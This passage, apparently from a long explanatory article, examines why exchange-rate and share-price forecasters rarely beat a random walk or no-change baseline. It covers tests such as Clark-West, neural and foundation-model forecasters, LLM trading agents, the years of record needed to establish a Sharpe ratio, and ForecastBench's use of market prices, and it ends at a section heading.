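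The result therefore depends on the size of b. *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think* (Engel, Mark and West, 2007) uses a deliberately low estimate of λ = 10 for quarterly data, which puts b at about 0.9. The middle value that Meese and Rogoff took from earlier research, λ = 6 for annual interest rates, becomes 24 for quarterly rates and puts b at 0.96. With either value of b, the exchange rate is so close to a random walk that nobody could tell the difference with fifty years of data.

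The general theorem requires some shocks to the fundamentals to be permanent, but it does not require this particular pattern of momentum. As b approaches 1, the permanent part of the fundamentals dominates the discounted sum, and expected changes in that part are zero. The theorem differs from the familiar argument that traders compete away predictable gains. Under that argument, exchange rates are still predictable whenever interest rates differ, because the currency with the higher interest rate must be expected to lose enough value to offset the extra interest.

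Even a model known for predictable movements can produce an exchange rate close to a random walk. In Rudiger Dornbusch's overshooting model, the ancestor of the Dornbusch-Frankel equation, an increase in the money supply weakens a currency more at first than in the long run, so the currency then partly recovers. Engel and colleagues set λ at 10 and let a quarter of any gap from purchasing power parity close every three months. A forecaster who knows the gap can then predict 1.2% of the variance of the exchange rate one quarter ahead. The share peaks at 2.7% after six quarters and falls to 1.8% after sixteen. These figures are much lower than the skill score of 0.22 at three years in the earlier calculation, even though the gap closes faster here, because new monetary shocks keep moving the level to which the exchange rate returns. The earlier calculation held parity fixed.

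None of this establishes that a high discount factor is the actual reason exchange rates look like random walks. Engel and West acknowledge that unobserved influences that follow random walks would produce the same behaviour. *Accounting for Exchange Rate Variability in Present-Value Models*, their other 2004 paper, allows for both explanations at once. Kano, in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals* (a later paper with the same main title), objects that a discount factor of one does not fit the data once the fundamentals come from a complete model of two economies. Kano argues that exchange rates and fundamentals would then move together in ways not seen in the data.

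### Explaining a movement and forecasting it

The theorem applies to forecasts made without knowledge of the future, but Meese and Rogoff gave their models the actual future values of the inputs. Rogoff raised this point in a published comment on the paper by Engel and colleagues. He argued that when an equation includes the interest-rate difference, the interest rates already reflect investors' expectations, so someone who has the actual money supplies, incomes and interest rates for November does not need to forecast anything beyond November. If the equation still misses the November exchange rate, the discount factor cannot explain the error, and the cause must be unstable coefficients, misspecification or some other fault.

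The worked example supports Rogoff. With b = 0.98, a forecaster who knows only last quarter's fundamentals can predict 0.013% of the variance. An analyst who has this quarter's fundamentals can calculate εₜ and explain all of it. If the models of the 1970s had been right, and their inputs complete and well measured, they should have beaten the random walk easily in 1983. The theorem can explain why later studies, which used only past data, found so little, but not why the models failed in 1983.

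Engel and colleagues have a separate answer to that. They argue that a test with actual inputs depends on how the analyst writes the equation. The forward rate f differs from the current rate by the interest-rate difference, so an analyst can replace that difference with f − s. Collecting the terms in s gives

s = x/(1 + λ) + λf/(1 + λ) + u/(1 + λ)

where u is the original error. With λ = 10, the new error is one eleventh as large, so its variance falls by a factor of 121. The economics has not changed, yet the equation now fits extremely well. Engel and colleagues concede that the manoeuvre cannot improve a genuine forecast, or they would be using it to get rich.

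Rogoff calls this a pitfall that most studies avoid. Forward and current rates move almost one for one, so the rewritten equation largely uses the exchange rate to explain itself. Rogoff's view of this example seems the better one. Still, the algebra does imply that a small error with actual inputs means little until the reader knows what those inputs were, because any price set in the same market at the same moment will make an equation look good.

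### Why the larger model starts behind

Even a useful model is at a disadvantage in a comparison of raw errors, because its users must estimate its coefficients. On a driftless random walk, as derived earlier, predicting a change of d adds E[d²] to the expected squared error. If an economist fits a regression to such a series, the estimated coefficients will differ from zero even though the true ones are all zero. With k coefficients and n observations, E[d²] is roughly kσ²/n, so estimating five coefficients from 50 observations raises the expected squared error by about 10%.

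Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, built their test around this handicap. It applies where the larger model becomes the smaller one when some coefficients are zero, as a regression for exchange-rate changes becomes the no-change forecast. If e is the actual change, the average advantage of the larger model in squared error is

mean[e² − (e − d)²] = 2·mean[ed] − mean[d²]

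If the predictors are useless, e is unrelated to d and the first term averages zero. The second term is always negative, so the larger model should lose even though the two models are identical at the true coefficients. To remove this disadvantage, the economist adds mean[d²] back, which leaves 2·mean[ed], the quantity from the earlier example. (For a baseline other than no change, the economist adds back the mean squared difference between the two forecasts.) The economist then divides the result by its standard error and rejects the hypothesis that the predictors are useless if the ratio exceeds 1.282 at the 10% level, or 1.645 at the 5% level.

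The correction matters a lot in practice. Clark and West ran 48 sets of simulations in which the extra predictors were worthless, so a test at the 10% level should have found a spurious gain about 10% of the time. The uncorrected comparison typically found one less than 1% of the time for forecasts one step ahead. A test that finds gains this rarely will also miss many real ones. The corrected test typically found a spurious gain 8% of the time, still slightly below the intended 10%.

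The earlier example showed that a model can pass this test and still forecast worse than no change because its predictions are too large. Estimation error can have the same effect, since the test concerns the true coefficients, while a forecaster has to use estimates. In the version of Dornbusch's model where the gap from parity predicts 1.2% of the variance, estimating one coefficient adds about 1/n of the variance to the expected squared error, where n is the number of quarters of data. A forecaster therefore needs more than 80 quarters to match the no-change forecast. With fewer, the no-change forecast has the lower expected error even though the larger model is true. Clark, in *Clark-McCracken test*, a thread on a forum for statistical software, advises forecasters to use the smaller model when it is the true one, but the smaller model can also forecast better when it is false.

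Engel and colleagues used purchasing power parity to forecast the Swedish krona sixteen quarters ahead, and the model passed the Clark-West test despite having larger errors than a no-change forecast. The Clark-West statistic was 2.16, well past the 5% threshold, but Theil's U was 1.99, so the mean squared error was nearly four times that of the no-change forecast. The predicted changes had a correlation of about 0.67 with the actual ones but were much too large. A rough calculation from these figures puts them at about two and a half times the size of the actual changes. Because the correlation was imperfect, the best forecasts would have been smaller than the actual changes, at about a quarter of the size of the model's predictions. Their RMSE would have been about a quarter below that of no change, but nobody knew the right size in advance.

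Rogoff wondered whether the Clark-West adjustment might sometimes be too generous. The Swedish case shows how it could be too generous for someone choosing a forecast. The d² that the adjustment adds back includes any part that comes from exaggerated predictions rather than from noise in the estimates. What remains, the average of ed, is proportional to the profit, before interest and costs, of a trader who stakes more when the predicted change is larger. Forecasts with large errors can therefore also do well on the test if they are valuable to a trader.

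### Other evidence for the models

Even if a correct model need not beat a random walk, failing to beat one is not evidence for a model, since a worthless model would fail too. Engel and colleagues acknowledge this, and therefore looked for other predictions of the present-value models that the data could contradict.

If the exchange rate reflects investors' expectations about fundamentals such as money, prices and interest rates, it should help to forecast them, whereas economists usually try to forecast the exchange rate from fundamentals. Engel and West found some evidence of this in quarterly data from 1974 to 2001 for the dollar against the currencies of the six other G7 countries. Engel and colleagues repeated the test for 18 countries with data through 2005. The exchange rate had modest forecasting power, which varied across countries and was most consistent for relative prices and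 interest rates. But they also found that fundamentals helped to predict exchange rates within the sample in a surprising number of cases, which fits less well with the theorem.

Engel and colleagues also asked whether the fundamentals vary enough to account for the large swings in exchange rates. With b = 0.95, the expected future path of relative money supplies and incomes could account for, on average, 48% of the variance of exchange-rate changes across 17 countries. They left out Canada, where the same calculation gave nearly seven times the actual variance. For the price levels in the Taylor-rule model, the average was only 19%. The fundamentals could therefore be important, but these figures cannot establish that exchange rates respond to them.

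The exchange rate's response to news is more direct evidence. When a government publishes a statistic, researchers can compare it with the median forecast from an earlier survey and measure how the exchange rate moves within minutes. In one study of announcements from 1992 to 1998, the dollar rose against all five currencies examined when American output, employment or inflation was higher than expected. The Frenkel-Bilson model predicts that the dollar will fall after unexpectedly high inflation. A rise makes sense if investors expect the central bank to respond with higher interest rates, as in the Taylor-rule models. A study of the years from 1979 to 1984, before the Federal Reserve had firmly established its reputation for fighting inflation, found no consistent response of the dollar to inflation news.

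Rogoff considers these reactions perhaps the models' most concrete success. But other influences seem to overwhelm them within a month, and he regards horizons from one month to one year as the most relevant for policy.

To measure longer-term expectations, Engel and colleagues used surveys in which professional forecasters predict output and inflation up to ten years ahead. They calculated the present value of these forecasts for the United States relative to 11 other countries and compared its changes with changes in the real exchange rate, the exchange rate adjusted for price levels. Higher expected American output went with a stronger dollar, with an estimate about three times its standard error. The estimate for inflation had the predicted sign but was only 1.6 times its standard error, or 1.9 times in a version that allowed for momentum in the exchange rate. They call this strong confirmation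 of the model, which seems too strong a claim to make from at most 19 observations per country.

Finally, Engel and colleagues returned to forecasting, pooling 18 currencies in one regression and forecasting each from 1983 to 2005 without using future inputs. One quarter ahead, purchasing power parity beat the no-change forecast for seven currencies and the monetary model beat it for six. Sixteen quarters ahead, parity beat it for 14 currencies, with an average Theil's U of 0.88 across all 18, and the monetary model for 11, with an average of 0.95. The Taylor-rule model beat it for only seven. The gains depended on pooling. When they fitted a separate regression to each currency, the average for parity at sixteen quarters was 1.33.

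Engel and colleagues admit that these gains are awkward for them, since they had just argued that the models should forecast poorly. They suggest that investors may demand a premium for holding certain currencies, which may rise and fall around a stable average. Such a premium doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem. In an example with plausible but invented parameters, it makes 2% of the variance predictable at one quarter and 21% at sixteen quarters. Their other explanation is that the gains may not last. The period contains fewer than six separate four-year changes, and all 18 exchange rates share the movements of the dollar.

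The results also depend on the baseline. At sixteen quarters, parity forecast better than a random walk with estimated drift for 17 of the 18 currencies. Engel and colleagues point out that no theory requires zero drift, and that choosing it because it performed well means choosing it with knowledge of the outcomes. The pound fell from $2.58 in June 1973 to $1.09 in February 1985, so a forecaster might well have expected it to fall further. By May 1988 it had recovered to $1.87. Rogoff replies that drift estimates are unstable in the same way as the economic models' coefficients, and that the driftless version is well known to be harder to beat. A gain over the version with drift may then show only that the drift was badly estimated.

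### A better fit since 1999

The most favourable recent result, from Engel and Wu's *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think* (2024), is about fit. They explained monthly changes in the dollar from January 1999 to August 2023 using real interest rates and inflation in both countries, the American trade balance, measures of financial risk and of demand for safe, easily sold dollar assets, and the previous month's real exchange rate. Across seven currencies, including the euro, the pound and the Canadian dollar, R-squared ranged from 0.24 to 0.38, or from 0.15 to 0.28 without the financial crisis years of 2008 and 2009. These figures are for changes, so they do not have the weakness of the 0.994 that a random walk produces in levels.

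The monthly R-squared is a safer guide to the model's fit than the paper's chart, which looks more impressive. Engel and Wu add up the fitted monthly changes and plot the total beside the actual exchange rate, and the correlations between the two range from 0.83 to 0.92. But the errors of a regression with a constant term sum to zero, so over the fitting period the fitted line must rise or fall by exactly as much as the actual one.

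The model did much worse for the Swiss franc and the yen, with an R-squared of about 0.1 and several coefficients of the wrong sign. Engel and Wu attribute this to long periods of falling prices, heavy intervention by the authorities, and investors' use of both currencies as refuges in a crisis. These explanations are reasonable, but they came after the model had failed.

The same regression, without the measure of demand for safe assets, fits poorly in the 1970s and 1980s. When Engel and Wu moved a twenty-year window forward from 1973, the fit improved almost continuously for most currencies. They attribute the improvement to monetary policy. In their model, if a central bank does not raise interest rates by more than the rise in inflation, investors' self-fulfilling expectations can push the exchange rate away from its fundamentals, and policy does not push it back. Most of the countries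 in the study adopted inflation targets in the early 1990s. In later windows, higher inflation in a country began to go with a stronger currency, as the theory predicts if investors trust the central bank to respond. But financial markets changed in many other ways over the same decades, and overlapping twenty-year windows do not show precisely when the fit improved.

Engel and Wu also ran a test like Meese and Rogoff's. They estimated the coefficients from the previous 240 months of data and applied them to the next month. By August 2023, the Clark-West statistic was above 1.96 for all seven currencies. They describe this as beating the random walk, but they report the statistic rather than the ratio of errors, so the result has the same limits as in the Swedish case. They also used monthly averages, which Meese and Rogoff had avoided for individual currencies. Even if daily rates follow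 a pure random walk, last month's average is a weak baseline for this month's. A forecaster who used the rate on the last day of the previous month would halve the mean squared error.

The test shows that the relationship holds outside the months used to estimate it, which was not true of the models of the 1970s. But it does not show that anyone could have used the relationship to forecast, because the inputs, as in 1983, are the actual values for the month being predicted. One of them is the gap between the yields on corporate bonds and safer interest rates, and an investor at the end of January does not yet know what that gap will be in February.

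## Neural forecasters on exchange rates and share prices

Developers of neural networks for forecasting usually test them on a shared collection of data sets. One of these, Exchange, contains daily exchange rates for the currencies of eight countries from 1990 to 2016. In the usual test, a model receives a stretch of recent values and forecasts up to 720 steps ahead. The other data sets record electricity use, road traffic, weather and the condition of electricity transformers, all of which follow a daily cycle. A network can do well on most of the collection by learning daily cycles, but this does not help it forecast exchange rates.

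### The last value on the Exchange data set

Ait Yahia and colleagues compared naive forecasts with linear maps, in which each forecast is a weighted sum of the previous 720 values. They calculated the weights by least squares, without training a neural network. Their naive forecast repeats the last value for Exchange and the last full day for the electricity and traffic data. The table gives mean squared errors over all steps up to the horizon, with each series rescaled to a variance of one in the fitting period.

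| Data set | Steps ahead | Naive forecast | Linear map | Skill score of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 96 | 0.321 | 0.133 | 0.59 |
| Electricity | 720 | 0.367 | 0.203 | 0.45 |
| Traffic | 96 | 1.217 | 0.385 | 0.68 |
| Traffic | 720 | 1.185 | 0.449 | 0.62 |
| Exchange | 96 | 0.081 | 0.084 | −0.04 |
| Exchange | 720 | 0.810 | 0.916 | −0.13 |

The wide margins on electricity and traffic are partly due to a weak baseline. Both series also have a weekly cycle, so repeating the last day predicts Friday's rush hour for Saturday. Predicting the long-run average for every hour would give an error of about 1 if the test period resembled the fitting period, and the naive forecast did worse than that on traffic. Repeating the same hour of the previous week would have been a fairer baseline. Still, the map's error of 0.385 on traffic is far below 1, so it had clearly learned something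 about the series.

On the Exchange data, the linear map did worse than the naive forecast, although it could have reproduced that forecast exactly by putting a weight of one on the latest value and zero on the other 719. Least squares instead fitted patterns that did not last beyond the fitting period. Regressions on exchange-rate changes have the same problem, but the map has 720 weights to estimate for every step ahead.

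Shrinking the weights did not help, probably because it pulled the forecasts towards the average of the 720 input values, and the last value is a much better forecast of a random walk. Ait Yahia and colleagues subtracted that average before applying the map and added it back afterwards, so with all the weights at zero the forecast is the average. When they allowed stronger shrinkage, it did better on the data they used to choose its strength, but the test error at 720 steps rose from 0.916 to 1.10. They attribute this to a difference between the period those data cover and the test period.

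They also tried a design that many recent small models use to save parameters, which forecasts each hour of the day only from earlier values at the same hour. This raised the error only slightly on electricity and traffic. Currencies have no such daily cycle, and when the researchers imposed a 24-step cycle on Exchange as a check, the error at 96 steps was 0.105. Most of the added error comes from using old prices. The newest price this design can use is 24 steps old for each of the first 24 forecasts, 48 for each of the next 24, and so on. The average age is 60 steps, compared with 48.5 for the last-value forecast. On a random walk, the expected squared error is proportional to the age of the price used, so the design's error should be about 24% higher than that of the last-value forecast, and it was 30% higher.

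Developers rarely report the naive forecast on these data sets. In *Attractor Memory for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) ranked their own model, Attraos, against eight others but did not include the naive forecast. The table shows their results on Exchange beside the last-value errors from Ait Yahia and colleagues.

| Method | Error at 96 steps | Error at 720 steps |
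|---|---|---|
| Last value | 0.081 | 0.810 |
| Attraos | 0.082 | 0.810 |
| Mamba4TS | 0.086 | 0.855 |
| S-Mamba | 0.087 | 0.860 |
| GPT4TS | 0.091 | 0.880 |
| Koopa | 0.093 | 0.908 |
| PatchTST | 0.093 | 0.900 |
| DLinear | 0.094 | 0.774 |
| iTransformer | 0.097 | 0.885 |
| RWKV-TS | 0.129 | 0.883 |

The comparison is approximate. Hu and colleagues gave each model 96 past values instead of 720, which would not by itself change the test dates, but their description of the experiments does not specify how they split the data. Some public code also drops the last incomplete batch of test cases, and Ait Yahia and colleagues found that five of the repositories they checked still did so by default. A difference of 0.001 between the last value and Attraos is therefore not meaningful. The larger gaps are harder to attribute to such differences. At 96 steps, for example, RWKV-TS had an error 59% above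 that of the last value. Attraos, the best network, seems to lead the others by 5% if the table omits the naive forecast, but it only matches that forecast, which has no parameters.

DLinear's result at 720 steps is the exception to the finding that no linear map beat the last value. DLinear handles the trend and the remainder separately, but it is mathematically a single linear map. Its advantage is 4%, and the test period of about 1,500 days fits only two non-overlapping forecasts of 720 steps. There may have been a trend to exploit, because on a driftless random walk an error of 0.081 at 96 steps implies about 0.60 at 720, well below the actual 0.810. Meese and Rogoff saw the same pattern in the yen, and they also had too few separate periods to tell a trend from chance.

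### Currency papers that report gains

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Exchange Rate Forecasting with Explainable Deep Learning Models*, tested nine neural networks on the dollar-yuan exchange rate. They began with 40 predictors, including trade figures, interest rates and share indices, and kept a small subset. TSMixer did best, and they recommend such models for practical forecasting. They did not compare the networks with a no-change forecast.

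Their published errors allow a rough check. On a random walk, the no-change forecast's error grows roughly with the square root of the horizon. If its average absolute error over 16 steps were 0.032, TSMixer's figure, its errors at the other horizons would be as follows.

| Steps ahead | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, starting from 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.054 | 0.062 |
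| TSMixer | 0.032 | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.063 |

The very close match suggests that TSMixer had learned to do little more than repeat the last value, though a model with the same percentage gain at every horizon would show the same growth. Only the missing baseline could show which explanation is right. Meng and colleagues also support their ranking with a chart in which TSMixer's forecasts closely track the actual rate, but any forecast near the last value would do the same.

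Information from later dates may also have leaked into training. They used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each part a model fitted to the other four. Unless researchers adapt this method to time series, at least four of the five tests use a model fitted partly to later data.

*Neural ARFIMA model for forecasting BRIC exchange rates with long memory* (Besher, Panja and colleagues, 2025) includes a naive forecast among its 16 comparisons. Its model, NARFIMA, fits a linear equation that allows shocks to fade very slowly, then gives the equation's errors, past exchange rates and economic indicators to a small neural network. The forecasts cover the currencies of Brazil, Russia, India and China from one to 48 months ahead. For the Brazilian real, NARFIMA had a Theil's U of 0.02 at one month, 0.38 at 12 months and 0.44 at 24 months.

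These gains are very large by the standards of this literature. Filippou and colleagues' one-month improvement across ten currencies corresponds to a Theil's U of 0.99. But the one-month test covers only October 2023, when NARFIMA's forecast of the Brazilian real was off by 0.04% and the naive forecast by 2.3%. NARFIMA's average error was 0.54% over three months and 1.37% over six, so the 0.04% was mostly luck. Besher and colleagues tested each horizon from only one starting date, and all the test periods end in the same month, so the results for different horizons are far from independent. They also used monthly averages, which make last month's figure a weak baseline. For India, NARFIMA was best at only three of the six horizons, and the naive forecast did relatively well at twelve months.

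Neural networks can do much better on prices that fall predictably. *Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics* (Buczyński, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) followed more than 100 models of used phones and laptops on Polish websites. The naive forecast was competitive with the networks up to a week ahead. A year ahead, the best network had an average error of 8.5%, compared with 14.9% for the best traditional statistical method. Used phones lose value as they age, and nobody can profit from this by buying phones and storing them. If a currency were expected to decline in a similar way, traders would sell it and quickly remove the predictable decline, except for the part that offsets interest.

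### How a forecast can lose in squared error and still rank shares well

Share prices are also close to random walks, but there are thousands of them, and an investor only needs to know which will do better than others. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025, revised November 2026) tests whether large general-purpose networks can predict this. These "foundation models" learn from many kinds of series in advance so that they can forecast a new one without further training, which is called zero-shot forecasting. The researchers collected daily share returns from 94 countries and regions over 34 years. Their main test covers American shares from 2001 to 2023, with 18 million forecasts of the next day's return.

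The R-squared figures here compare each model with a forecast of zero return above the risk-free interest rate. This baseline is nearly the no-change forecast for the price, and it is much harder to beat than the average price level. Chronos, a foundation model from Amazon, had an R-squared of −46.86% when it received the previous five days of returns. With 21, 252 and 512 days, the figures were −23.84%, −2.49% and −1.37%. CatBoost, a conventional method that adds up many small decision trees, did much better, at −0.25% to −0.03%, but it also failed to beat a forecast of zero.

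The researchers then ranked the shares each day by predicted return. They used half of an imaginary portfolio to buy the top tenth and half to sell short the bottom tenth, which means borrowing shares and selling them to profit if their price falls. With 512 days of history, CatBoost's portfolio returned 47% a year before trading costs and had a Sharpe ratio of 6.39.

Both results can be true. Informative predictions can have a larger squared error than a naive baseline because they are too large, as in the earlier example of a currency that moves 1% a month. A ranking depends only on the order of the predictions, so exaggerating them all by the same factor doesn't change it.

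Suppose that daily returns have a standard deviation of 3%, and their predictable part has one of 0.1%. A perfect forecast of the predictable part has an R-squared of (0.1/3)², or 0.11%. Doubling every prediction lowers the R-squared to zero, and tripling every prediction lowers it to −0.33%, but all three forecasts select the same shares. If the predictable part follows a normal distribution, the top tenth of shares earns on average 0.18% a day more than the typical share, and the bottom tenth 0.18% less. The portfolio then gains 0.18% a day, or 44% a year, although the R-squared is at most 0.11%.

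Such a small advantage is reliable only because the portfolio spreads it over many shares. The test covers an average of about 3,100 shares a day, with about 310 on each side of the portfolio, so much of the luck in individual returns cancels out. It does not cancel out this way for a currency trader with ten exchange rates, most of them against the same dollar.

The table compares several models given 512 days of history. TimesFM is a foundation model from Google.

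| Model | R-squared | Annual return before costs | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.03% | 47.0% | 6.39 |
| Chronos, zero-shot | −1.37% | 20.2% | 2.92 |
| Chronos, public version trained further on US returns | −1.89% | −0.9% | −0.32 |
| Small Chronos, trained only on US returns | −0.59% | 36.8% | 5.42 |
| Small TimesFM, trained on global returns and company data | −1.3% | 50.0% | 7.62 |

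The small TimesFM had the highest return and Sharpe ratio of the five, although its R-squared was well below CatBoost's. The mismatch was even more extreme for Toto, another zero-shot model, which had an R-squared of −111% and a Sharpe ratio of 6.10. An R-squared that low implies that Toto's predicted returns were about as large as the actual ones, which is far too large for forecasts of daily share prices, yet it still ranked the shares in a useful order.

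A model with a poor R-squared can also rank shares poorly, however. Trading on zero-shot Chronos forecasts made from only five days of history lost 31% a year. Rahimikia and colleagues explain that the model seems to have extended recent movements, whereas daily returns tend to reverse. Betting against the forecasts would have made money before costs, but an investor would have had to know that in advance.

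The training data for the public versions of Chronos and TimesFM may also have included part of the test period. Such leakage would normally raise their scores, so it does not explain their poor results. The researchers avoided this problem in the small versions by training a new one for each year only on data from earlier years. Adding artificial series to the training data improved TimesFM almost as much as adding real company data did, so the gain did not depend on the economic content of the added data.

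### What trading costs do to the result

CatBoost's portfolio, which may change every day, gains 47.0% a year before trading costs, or 0.186% a day. Rahimikia and colleagues calculated returns after a daily charge of 0.2% of the value of all positions. Over 252 trading days the charge totals 50.4%, which turns CatBoost's gain into a loss of 3.4% and lowers its Sharpe ratio from 6.39 to −0.47. At 0.4% a day, every model in their cost comparison loses money. With charges of 0.11% for large companies and 0.21% for small ones, CatBoost's Sharpe ratio is 0.16, and the highest is 0.71, for a small TimesFM trained partly on artificial series.

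These calculations include a trading cost for every position every day, even those the investor keeps from the day before, which can overstate the total. The actual cost would depend on how many shares change places in the ranking, and an investor could trade less often. But short-selling brings borrowing fees, and large orders move prices against the trader.

The gains also came mainly from small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade. CatBoost's portfolio returned 126% a year before costs among the smallest quarter of companies, but only 1.4% among the largest quarter, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.16. In the full set of shares, weighting each company by its market value cut the return from 47% to 3.5%. This makes sense because traders remove a predictable movement only when it is worth more than the cost of trading on it. The portfolios also did worse towards the end of the test period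 with every model.

### Language models that trade shares

Other researchers have built trading agents from language models. These agents read news and company reports as well as prices, and decide each day whether to buy, hold or sell. The usual baseline is buy-and-hold, which means buying the share on the first day and keeping it. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence for such agents in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* and found that most of the tests were short and covered few shares. TradingAgents was tested on three shares over three months, FinMem on five shares over six months, and FinAgent on six shares over six months. The longest test in the review, for MarketSenseAI 2.0, lasted two years and covered 100 shares.

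Li and colleagues re-ran FinMem and FinAgent over October 2022 to April 2023 on four of the shares from the original tests. The table shows total returns in percent, with the simple average of the four in the last column. ARIMA is a standard statistical method that forecasts a series from its own past values.

| Strategy | Tesla | Netflix | Amazon | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
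| Buy-and-hold | −20.5 | 43.1 | −13.3 | 21.2 | 7.6 |
| FinMem, as its developers reported | 61.8 | 36.4 | 4.9 | 23.3 | 31.6 |
| FinMem with GPT-4o | 5.3 | 16.2 | −20.1 | 12.8 | 3.6 |
| FinMem with GPT-4o-mini | 19.9 | 32.5 | 2.8 | −7.1 | 12.0 |
| FinAgent with GPT-4o | 27.4 | 25.7 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 15.5 |
| FinAgent with GPT-4o-mini | 29.1 | 7.5 | 11.8 | 7.4 | 13.9 |
| ARIMA | 15.0 | 23.8 | −4.8 | 44.8 | 19.7 |

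Neither version of FinMem came near the published average. The original papers left out details such as trading costs, so the re-run could not match their conditions exactly. Three of the four re-run agents beat buy-and-hold on average, but ARIMA beat all four.

The re-run agents did worse than buy-and-hold on both shares that rose, and better in seven of eight cases on the two that fell. An agent with no skill would produce the same pattern if it kept part of its money in cash. Keeping half in cash throughout would have lost about 10% on Tesla, ten points better than buy-and-hold, and gained about 22% on Netflix, about 22 points worse. A fairer baseline would hold the agent's average amount of each share throughout. The agents' profits on Tesla while the share fell by a fifth are better evidence of skill in timing purchases, but they come from one share in one half-year.

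The choice of shares is another problem. Researchers who pick Tesla and Amazon today know that both companies grew enormously, which nobody knew in 2004. Li and colleagues therefore built a test, FINSABER, that covers two decades and more than 100 shares, chosen from historical lists that include companies later removed from the market. On this test, the advantages reported for language-model agents shrank markedly. The agents took too little risk when the market rose, so they lagged behind buy-and-hold, and too much when it fell.

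Leakage should have helped the agents in this test. GPT-4o was released in 2024, so its training text probably describes many of the events in the test, including which companies prospered. Li and colleagues gave the agents only news and prices from before each decision, but this could not remove what the model had learned in training. This makes the disappointing results more convincing, but it would have made a gain hard to interpret.

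### How long a trading record must be

Six months is too short to distinguish a good trader from a lucky one, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a strategy earns an average return of m a year above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of s, so that its Sharpe ratio is S = m/s. If returns in different years are independent, the standard error of the average over T years is s/√T. The average divided by its standard error is then

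m ÷ (s/√T) = S√T

For the result to differ from zero at the conventional 5% threshold, S√T must exceed 1.96, which gives

T = (1.96/S)²

A Sharpe ratio of 0.5 is a respectable figure for a long-term investment. Distinguishing it from zero takes (1.96/0.5)² = 15.4 years.

| Annual Sharpe ratio | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 15 |
| 1 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 |
| 6.39 | 0.09 |

Recording the same returns daily does not reduce the number of years needed. It gives 252 times as many observations, but the daily Sharpe ratio is smaller by a factor of √252, and the two effects cancel. After 15 years, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would have only about an even chance of passing the test. It would need 31 years for an 80% chance.

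By the same formula, a six-month test requires a Sharpe ratio of about 2.8 for statistical significance, and a three-month test requires about 3.9. The highest figure in FinMem's published results for the four shares is 2.68, for Tesla, and none of the agents that Li and colleagues re-ran exceeded 1.71. None of these results would be significant on its own, even before allowing for the number of agents and shares. Li and colleagues mention a recommendation of at least three years of data for daily trading, but three years is long enough to establish significance only for a Sharpe ratio above 1.13.

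Comparing an agent with buy-and-hold can take even longer. The test then depends on the ratio of the average yearly difference between the two returns to the standard deviation of that difference. An agent that beats buy-and-hold by an average of five percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 20 points, has a ratio of 0.25 and needs 61 years of data.

Spreading a strategy over many shares is the practical way to get an answer sooner, because independent bets raise the Sharpe ratio. CatBoost's Sharpe ratio of 6.39 before costs could be distinguished from luck in about five weeks, so the 23 years of data leave no doubt that its ranking contained information. But its ratio was 0.16 among large companies and also 0.16 after the lower set of costs, and either result would take 150 years to distinguish from zero.

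A long record without leakage is also hard to obtain for a language-model agent. A test on the past 20 years could detect a Sharpe ratio of 0.44, but the model's training data probably covers most of those years. Trading on new prices avoids leakage, but few investors will still be using the same model after 15 years.

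## AI forecasters that are shown the market price

Questions about single events can test a forecaster much faster than share prices, because hundreds of them may resolve within a few months. Many also have a strong baseline, which is the price on a prediction market. People there trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents is a public estimate that the event has a 36% chance. An AI system that repeats these prices will look like a skilled forecaster.

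### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark whose questions have no known answer when forecasters submit their predictions, which keeps the answers out of the models' training text. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs it and releases new questions every two weeks. Half are market questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of protests. A typical dataset question asks whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Forecasters give one probability for a market question and up to eight for a dataset question, at horizons from a week to ten years.

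FRI builds each set of questions ten days before the forecasts are due and records the price of every market question the same day. (For Metaculus, the "price" is a median of users' forecasts.) AI developers receive the questions and these prices 24 hours before the deadline. On the main leaderboard, their systems may also search the web and combine several models.

In July 2024, FRI gave 200 of the questions to 500 members of the public and to 39 superforecasters, people with a consistently strong record in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters' median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public and 0.122 for the best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The leading models all had the market prices in their prompts. With the same instructions but no prices, Claude scored 0.136. Its score on dataset questions was 0.138 in both versions, so the whole difference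 came from market questions, where the price improved its score from 0.133 to 0.107. Part of that improvement was automatic, because the benchmark scored forecasts on unresolved market questions by their distance from the latest market price.

### Why the price is the no-change forecast

A contract on a yes-or-no question ends at 1 or 0, and using its current price as the forecast amounts to predicting no change. In a well-informed market, the outcome y equals the price p plus an error e that averages zero given everything traders know. A forecaster who submits p + d instead is like one who predicts a change of d in a random walk. Without information that the price lacks, the departure only adds E[d²] to the expected squared error.

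The unavoidable error varies from question to question. When a market price of 50% is correct, even the best forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.02 when a price of 98% is correct. A raw Brier score therefore depends heavily on the choice of questions.

Actual prices fall short of this ideal. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Matching the frequency of events is also fairly easy, since pricing every contract at the average rate would do it. Metaculus users submit forecasts instead of trading, so nobody there can profit by trading against a bad forecast. An AI forecaster can therefore probably improve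 on the price, but only a test can show by how much.

### From a Brier score to a gain over the price

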